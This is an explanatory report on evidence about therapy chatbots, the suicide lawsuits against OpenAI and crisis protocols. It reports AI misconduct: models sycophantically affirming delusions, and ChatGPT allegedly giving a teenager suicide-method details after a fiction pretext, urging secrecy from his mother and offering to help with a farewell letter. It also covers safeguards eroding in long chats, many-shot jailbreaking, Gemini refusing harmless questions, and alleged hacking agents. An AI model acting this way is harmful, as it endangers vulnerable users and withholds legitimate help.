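The team also built software to detect signs of danger. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, writes that when the software found them, a button connecting the user to emergency services or a crisis line began to flash. A member of staff also called or texted the user. Therabot still continued the conversation, because Jacobson feared that cutting people off would leave those who refused other help without any support.

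Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Assuming Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one in every 2,000 replies. That rate is low, but it amounts to about one correction for every eight users. At that rate per user, an app with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections in eight weeks, and an unsupervised app would have no staff to make them.

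The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team, so its safety record is weak evidence of how Therabot would perform alone, and weaker evidence of how a commercial app built on a different model would perform. Heinz said at the time that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Jacobson told Hepburn that later trials would rely more on automatic risk detection, because a service in which people read everything could not reach many patients. Those trials should give better evidence about a product that could be sold.

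According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), several studies were finishing or about to start in July 2026, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring Therabot to the public. In August, Therabot was still available only to people in approved studies.

### Comparisons with ChatGPT and with people

At least one trial has directly addressed Torous's question about ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no treatment. ChatMind's sessions followed solution-focused therapy, in which the patient looks for small practical steps. The ChatGPT group talked to the chatbot about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks.

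Compared with no treatment, ChatMind and ChatGPT improved depression scores by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.47 and 0.44, respectively). Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety or improved well-being. More people completed all their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the therapy app, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Jacobson could also object that ChatMind relied on prompts and software built around a general model, which is closer to the approach he thinks weak than to Therabot's. Even so, the result suggests that people with mild problems may get similar benefits from a therapy app and a general-purpose assistant, which complicates the case for laws that restrict only therapy apps. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was another three-way comparison, between a specialised chatbot,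 a general-purpose one and a web page, but it was a pilot with 45 students and could not establish whether any of them worked.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, used a better design to compare a chatbot with people. They divided 90 anxious young adults in China into three groups. One received four weeks of CBT from a chatbot, another received it from trained psychology and psychiatry students but was led to believe the therapist was an AI, and the third received no treatment. Because both treated groups thought they were talking to a machine, their expectations should have been similar.

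Anxiety fell both in the group that used the chatbot and in the group that talked to the disguised students, but neither did significantly better than the untreated group. Without the untreated group for comparison, the improvement could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the conversations. Participants also thought they had benefited less from the chatbot than from the disguised students. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and the researchers allowed access only at scheduled times, while Therabot's users valued being able to use it at any hour.

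The largest of these trials had more favourable results. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, tested a chatbot called Kai on distressed university students in Israel. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a further analysis of the data, reports that 329 students used Kai, 324 attended in-person group therapy and 324 were put on a wait list. Kai's users improved more than the wait-list group in depression, anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction. ConsultantLive (2026) described the outcomes as comparable to those of group therapy.

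Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, so an independent replication would be valuable. Only 64% of participants completed the three-month assessment. The students began with an average PHQ-9 score of 7.9, in the mild range, and the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Kai, like Therabot, had human backup. According to EurekAlert!, a support team is available at all hours, and the software alerts it when a user seems to be at risk.

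Results from people already seeking care are less encouraging. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial that offered Wysa to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial had only 76 patients and lost track of 30, so it could easily have missed a benefit. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports another disappointing trial, in people with these conditions around the time of pregnancy and birth.

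*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review with a similar conclusion. Generative chatbots modestly reduced depressive symptoms in trials, but the trials were too weak to show that the technology itself was responsible. That seems a fair reading. A chatbot probably helps some people with mild or moderate symptoms for a few weeks, at least compared with nothing. There is much less reason to think that a specialised chatbot works better than ChatGPT, and very little evidence about severe illness.

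### Good technique and dangerous replies

Some researchers have judged chatbots on how well they conduct a session, not on whether patients recover. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial by Limbic, a British company, in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based session. Limbic's system, which adds specialised software to a language model, scored higher on CBT than both plain language models and licensed therapists. This is limited evidence, since Limbic tested its own product over a single session, but the comparison with plain models is useful because they are what most people use.

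PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that a chatbot scored 38.1 on a scale for rating CBT, slightly below the average of 40.3 for human professionals in earlier studies. The difference was not statistically significant when the chatbot was compared with only the six most rigorous of those studies. The chatbot did better than people at expressing empathy and validating feelings, but worse at the structured techniques specific to CBT.

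In tests at Stanford University, Moore and colleagues (2025) used clinical guidelines to establish what a good therapist does, then checked whether language models, including GPT-4o, did the same. A central finding, reported in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, was that being good at validation can be dangerous when the patient is wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers gave models short descriptions of people with conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. They then asked questions that psychologists use to measure stigma, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The answers showed stigma towards the people described. A patient whose therapist showed such stigma might well stop treatment.

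In another experiment, the researchers gave the models messages that a therapist might hear from someone who was delusional, or who hinted at suicide without mentioning it. One user was convinced of being already dead. A therapist would acknowledge how frightening this must be and gently bring the person back to reality, without agreeing or arguing. Some models instead went along with the delusion, which Moore and colleagues attributed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Some also answered only the literal question when a message hinted at suicide. Larger and newer models were not reliably better.

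The researchers concluded that language models should not replace therapists, though they saw other uses for them in clinical work. Part of their argument, which does not depend on the test results, is that a therapeutic relationship requires someone with an identity and something at stake, and that better replies would not supply this. Therabot's alliance scores count against this view if the patient's experience of the relationship is what matters, but not if the therapist must really care what happens.

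According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations*, psychologists who reviewed chatbot counselling sessions found that the models validated harmful beliefs too readily, gave the same advice to people in different situations and sometimes handled crises badly. The psychologists also considered phrases such as "I understand" deceptive when they came from a machine.

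### Whether newer models are safer

There were signs of improvement soon after the Stanford tests. In June 2025 Hepburn sent several chatbots the same sentence about feeling overwhelmed, which hinted at suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT and Claude gave crisis line details and asked a follow-up question, whereas a few months earlier such assistants had more often given a set response and stopped. Gemini and Copilot gave the crisis line without inviting more conversation. A chatbot on Character.AI did not display the service's help button. The test was informal and used only one message, so it shows a change in behaviour but not how reliable that behaviour was over a long conversation.

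The ratings of CBT sessions suggest that technique has improved too. It is less clear whether sycophancy has declined enough for a delusional patient to be safe. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review identified 22 kinds of harm but found it unclear how often sycophancy occurred or how it affected users.

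Models change faster than researchers can test them. Therabot's trial used models that its team has since stopped using, and Huang and colleagues did not publish their results for GPT-3.5 until May 2026. Developers have replaced GPT-4o several times since Moore and colleagues studied it. A good or bad result for one of these models does not prove that a later one would perform the same way, and users of a commercial app may get a new model without noticing.

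Automated tests could shorten the delay. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026), from a team at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, presents software designed to look for warning signs from users and bad replies from the chatbot. A regulator could require a company to run such tests whenever it changed its model, although a test would catch only the dangers its designers had thought of.

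### The FDA and the wellness label

The FDA has not yet decided what it would require. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on generative AI tools available to the general public, which include the most widely used chatbots.

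The committee only advises the FDA. As of December 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI tool for mental health, according to Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025). In August 2026, Valley News reported that no federal agency had settled who was responsible for overseeing such tools.

Therabot's team had hoped for FDA clearance in 2025, but Heinz now doubts that it will ever come. He told Valley News that the agency is used to drugs and apps that stay the same, whereas developers keep changing a generative chatbot. Authorising one fixed version might leave patients with an outdated model, but if the FDA let developers update it without restriction, patients would soon be using a different product from the one tested in the trial.

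Most companies can avoid FDA oversight by not claiming to treat anything. Under the federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, including those for relaxation and managing stress. An app that promises to treat generalised anxiety disorder falls under FDA oversight, but the same app with the same replies may not if the company promises only to help people feel calmer. The FDA can also consider advertisements and other evidence of what a company intends, but careful companies keep those consistent with the label.

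Earkick, an app with a cartoon panda as its chatbot, shows how easily a company can change the way it describes its product. In a September 2025 Associated Press report carried by Newsday, its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said the company had at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. After users called it one in their reviews, the company adopted the word so that the app would appear in searches. By that September, as state laws were coming into force, the website had replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care".

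The wellness exemption makes sense for a meditation timer, which could do little harm. A generative chatbot is harder to call low-risk, whatever its owner promises, because, as Heinz said of Therabot, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". The exemption also puts companies that test their chatbots at a disadvantage. A company that runs a trial and claims to treat depression must satisfy the FDA, while a competitor can sell an untested chatbot by calling it a wellness product.

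## Suicide lawsuits against OpenAI

People in crisis also talk to general-purpose assistants, which the FDA's advisers set aside. Plaintiffs are now asking American courts to decide what the companies behind these assistants owe such users. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Dozens of other private plaintiffs and nine US states have since sued the company, though not all over suicides.

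### What the Raines allege

Neither side disputes that Adam, a high school student in California, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, or that he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. They disagree about how the chatbot's replies affected him. The account below comes from the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers. The family has not yet proved it in court.

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and saw no meaning in life, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents allege that from January it answered questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. When it resisted one question, he said he was creating a character, and it answered. His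 parents say ChatGPT had suggested that excuse by offering to help if he was asking as a writer.

In March and April 2025, Adam Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts and said no one else knew of them. His parents acknowledge that it sometimes suggested medical attention or seeking help. They allege that it also advised him not to confide in his mother for now, and discouraged him from leaving something in view that might have led his family to stop him. In his last days it allegedly offered to help him write a farewell letter. On the final night it discussed his preparations with him and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

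The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates the probability that a message or image contains self-harm, flagged 377 of the messages in Adam's conversations, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They say ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, and that by March he was using the chatbot for nearly four hours a day. Yet they say the system gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations.

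A flag means only that a message seems to be about self-harm. A plea for help could trigger one as easily as a plan could, so the total does not show how well ChatGPT replied. Nor does the lawyers' count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, since a reply urging him to call a crisis line could count as a mention. The flags are more relevant to the family's argument that OpenAI was able to see a worsening pattern and did not act on it.

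The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details, imitated empathy, agreed too readily and kept prompting him to continue, which they say fostered dependence. They accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety testing to release the model in May 2024. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that the company had also loosened its instructions to the model on handling suicide before Adam died.

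The plaintiffs want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end ChatGPT conversations about suicide methods, and notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Therabot's developers, by contrast, kept their chatbot talking to people at risk so as not to leave them without support.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent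 and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

Most of this is compatible with the family's account. ChatGPT could have urged Adam to seek help a hundred times and also given him dangerous answers, sometimes in the same reply. The family's own lawyers quote him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it could also support the argument that the replies were dangerous, because crisis protocols exist to protect vulnerable users. The argument from the terms of use seems weaker morally than legally. A contract is unlikely to deter suicidal teenagers, and OpenAI had reason to expect that some of them would try to get round the safeguards.

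The Raines' case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge in San Francisco could manage them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50. A year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

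### The suits that followed

Seven more suits were filed in California courts in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The plaintiffs in the other three say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The plaintiffs in all seven accuse OpenAI of releasing a model it knew to be sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

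The four families also rely on criminal law in their civil suits. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, they allege that OpenAI violated a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's family also alleges manslaughter. The families cite these statutes to show that the company fell below the standard of care the law requires. The word "deliberately" will be an obstacle because they would have to connect an intention to something that software wrote.

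On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state cites Adam Raine's death, and Attorney General James Uthmeier also highlighted Enneking's. Uthmeier said OpenAI never alerted the authorities to Enneking's "imminent and specific plans", according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). Florida wants civil penalties and an order that would, among other things, stop the company collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. OpenAI replied that it had built a more protective version for minors, used software to predict users' ages and defaulted to that version when unsure. It acknowledged that this work "will not bring a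 child back".

British Columbia's suit, filed in a California federal court in September 2026, concerns a school shooting, but it raises the same question of when a company should call for help. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused. If that is true, OpenAI's leaders decided not to intervene, whereas the Raines describe a system in which nobody stepped in. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT users choose a contact whom it can alert in a suicidal crisis.

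On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They say ChatGPT has coached users to kill themselves or others, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI designed it to encourage emotional dependence (Katz 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

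| Legal theory | Who relies on it | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The Raines, other private plaintiffs, Florida | The design was unsafe and contributed to the harm |
| Failure to warn | The Raines, other private plaintiffs | The company knew of a danger, or should have, and a warning could have prevented harm |
| Deceptive practice | Florida and the eight states | The company misled consumers about safety |
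| Public nuisance | Florida and the eight states | The company's conduct endangered the public's health or safety |

Deceptive practice is probably the easiest of these claims to prove, because a state can usually win penalties without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The state can rely on what OpenAI said about safety and what its employees knew at the time. But a ruling that the company misled parents would not by itself establish how a chatbot should answer a suicidal person.

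The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*. They also raise issues that have little to do with suicide, including agents that hacked into other companies and the development of self-improving models, which they want restricted. OpenAI said that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also asked for rules that would apply to the whole industry, not just one company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

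### Product, service or speech

Much in these lawsuits depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, while a service provider is generally liable only for negligence. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

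The best-known ruling comes from a suit against Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a strict liability claim to proceed, rejecting the company's argument that software cannot be a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction would be hard to apply to ChatGPT. Its memory feature is clearly part of the design, but a sentence that validates a suicidal thought is an expression that may also result from training that rewarded the model for agreeing with people.

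In the same order, the judge declined at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The order decided only which claims could proceed, and it does not bind California's state courts. Treating the output as speech would not by itself rule out liability. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Lawyers on the other side worry that juries will punish creators for the reactions of a tiny fraction of their audience.

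### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most", that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

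This concession matters because people who confide in a chatbot tend to have long conversations. Conversation length probably makes a difference for two reasons. A model produces each reply from the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in which it has played a sympathetic confidant, it is most likely to continue in that role. The training that taught it to change course may also have relied mostly on short examples. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a related effect. They filled a model's input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and the more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question itself.

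Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. In a very long conversation, the earliest messages may drop out, including the one where the user first described a suicide plan. A memory feature may store a user's hobbies and age but not how much danger the user is in.

Moderation software that scores each message separately can also miss risk that builds up gradually over many turns. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research in which such risk escaped checks on keywords or single replies. That may be why Adam's last photograph scored zero, if the software judged it without the months of messages before it. A system that assessed the whole conversation would probably catch more cases, but it would have to keep and analyse a detailed record of the user's mental state.

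Sycophancy makes all this worse. Adam once played down an injury after ChatGPT had given him first-aid advice, and his parents allege that the chatbot backed down and changed the subject to his depression. Someone determined to avoid help can keep pushing back like this for weeks.

### How many users talk about suicide

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

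The company worked with clinicians to define such conversations, then used automated tools to measure how often they occurred. It warned that these conversations are rare enough for small differences in method to change the result considerably. For example, a tool that wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand would add about 800,000 people to the total. Tools also miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because the conversations are private.

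The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. That yearly figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one, and many of the same people probably appear in OpenAI's count week after week. But many people in danger will use a service that has hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with even 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would affect 12,000 people a week.

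### Tests of how chatbots answer

In the same week that the Raines sued, researchers at RAND published one of the more systematic tests of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions and asked 13 clinical experts to grade them by how much an answer might help someone harm themselves. Very low-risk questions were about things like statistics, while very high-risk ones were about practical details. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies.

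ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish one level of risk from another, and ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions that the experts considered high-risk. Gemini was much less likely to answer at all, even when the question was harmless, which can withhold information that a worried parent or a student writing an essay may need.

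The test could not have detected the failure that the Raines describe, because each question stood alone, with no earlier conversation and nobody arguing with a refusal. OpenAI's own tests came closer. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, OpenAI put the reliability of its latest models above 95%. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, chose the conversations and defined the correct behaviour.

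OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide. All the incidents in the eight states' suits may have happened before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But in October Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

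### Did ChatGPT cause these deaths?

A detailed record of one person's conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, whether it had information about the user's age, and whether its replies became more dangerous over time. If the passages in the Raine complaint are accurate and in context, they prove that GPT-4o could give a suicidal teenager replies that no competent counsellor would give.

Nobody can tell from the record what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. He might have told his mother, found the same information elsewhere, or died sooner. The record contains only what he chose to type, and leaves out most of what was happening at home, at school and in any treatment. Suicide usually has several causes, and people who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so heavy use before a death could result from the crisis as well as contribute to it.

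To hold a defendant liable, California law generally requires that their conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for one death even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it contributed to. Legislators could not learn from a verdict for the Raines whether chatbots make suicide more common.

Judging from a count of deaths whether ChatGPT contributes to suicide requires a base rate, the number of deaths to expect anyway. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it in their last weeks. Fifty lawsuits is far fewer, but the number of lawsuits doesn't measure harm, because most families never search the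 conversations or sue. The Raines found Adam's conversations only after his death.

Court records do not include people whom a chatbot has helped, and the evidence about them is thin. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty said, without being prompted, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the families' accounts. They have similar limits, because the students had chosen to use Replika and to answer the survey, people who had died could not take part, and nobody can know what the students would have done without the chatbot.

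Better evidence would have to come from comparing groups of people. For example, researchers could compare deaths among similar users before and after OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to suicidal messages. They would need to link private conversations to death records, because OpenAI can see that someone has stopped using ChatGPT but usually not why.

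## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and the crisis protocols required by law

The Raines complain that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages for months and nobody called them. OpenAI can now alert someone, but for adults only if they have arranged it in advance. On 7 May 2026 it began offering Trusted Contact, which lets a ChatGPT user name a friend or relative whom the company may contact if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide.

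### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure, and its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds some details. The user must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and have a personal account. In the settings, they enter one adult's email address and, ideally, a phone number. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, which they have a week to accept. The feature stays inactive until they do. If they decline or let the invitation lapse, the user can ask someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement later.

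Once the contact has accepted, software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. In May OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but by August its help page referred to suicide. If the software changed along with the wording, the feature may now miss people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

When the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start. OpenAI says that if the user does not receive this notice, reviewers will not see the conversation and the contact will not be notified.

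A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour, which is fast for a service staffed day and night, but some emergencies unfold sooner. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. Trusted Contact is better suited to a crisis that builds over weeks, as Adam Raine's did.

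If the reviewers are concerned, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app, saying that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern and asking the contact to check in. OpenAI does not share the conversation, so the contact has to ask the user to find out whether they described a plan for that night or a thought that had passed. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking directly about suicide, since research shows that the question does not make people more suicidal. It also tells contacts to call emergency services if the person cannot stay safe, and assures them that they are not responsible for the outcome.

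### Who is likely to sign up

Many users probably don't know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter, who used ChatGPT, nor her editor had ever seen the chatbot mention it. A colleague who opened a new account did not see it mentioned either. When they asked the voice version about the feature, it first suggested that they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures.

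Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, held focus groups with members about chatbots. The members wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

Those members had already learned to ask other people for help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), died by suicide at 29, before Trusted Contact existed. She had confided in the chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best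 friend. Someone determined to hide suicidal thoughts from the people close to them seems unlikely to nominate one of those people as a contact, unless ChatGPT suggests it while the person is still well.

### Alerts to parents and other companies' protocols

OpenAI has offered alerts to parents since September 2025. The alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check for serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before the company notifies a parent. OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations relating to violence. As with Trusted Contact, parents do not see the conversations. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent finds out if the teenager does so.

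This partly provides the parental notification that the Raines want a court to order, but it does nothing for a teenager who has not linked an account. Teenagers also have less choice than adults. An adult can pick a sister over a violent partner, but a teenager whose distress comes from home may have only the parent to link to. OpenAI's announcement of the controls, *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), acknowledges that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that this is better than staying silent.

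Meta made the same choice when it introduced parental alerts in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), staff review every conversation that its software flags, and the company alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Common Sense Media criticized Meta's detection software for missing explicit disclosures of self-harm by testers using teenagers' accounts, but that assessment may predate the alerts.

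Google and Anthropic concentrate on referring users to crisis services. When Gemini, Google's assistant, detects a possible suicidal crisis, it displays a panel through which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). Claude, Anthropic's assistant, shows a banner that leads to local helplines. The banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or worrying about a friend. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer help needlessly than miss someone, and that the banner will not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it.

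| Service | What a user in crisis sees | Whom the company may alert | Human review before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, adults | Crisis line details and, with a contact, notice of a possible alert | One contact chosen by the user | Yes |
| ChatGPT, linked teenagers | Crisis line details | The linked parent | Yes, for self-harm and disordered eating |
| Meta AI, supervised teenagers | Helpline details and advice to tell a trusted adult | The supervising parent | Yes |
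| Gemini | A lasting panel for reaching a hotline | None announced | Not applicable |
| Claude | A banner leading to helplines and a safety plan | None announced | Not applicable |

### What the twelve state laws require

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, Hawaii and New York are already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

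All twelve laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, alongside other duties such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. An operator without such a protocol usually may not offer its chatbot in the state. Some of the laws extend the protocol to other dangers, including eating disorders and violence towards others. Hawaii's law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

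Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go beyond referral and require escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a companion chatbot to first give the user contact details and a link for 988, the national crisis line, though it may offer a youth line instead if the user is under 25. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must intervene further, and the operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how.

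Adam Raine's case shows why that second step matters. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help, which OpenAI cites in its defence, might satisfy a law that required only referrals. Under a rule like Oregon's, the company would also have to explain what clinical expertise recommends when the first few referrals have failed.

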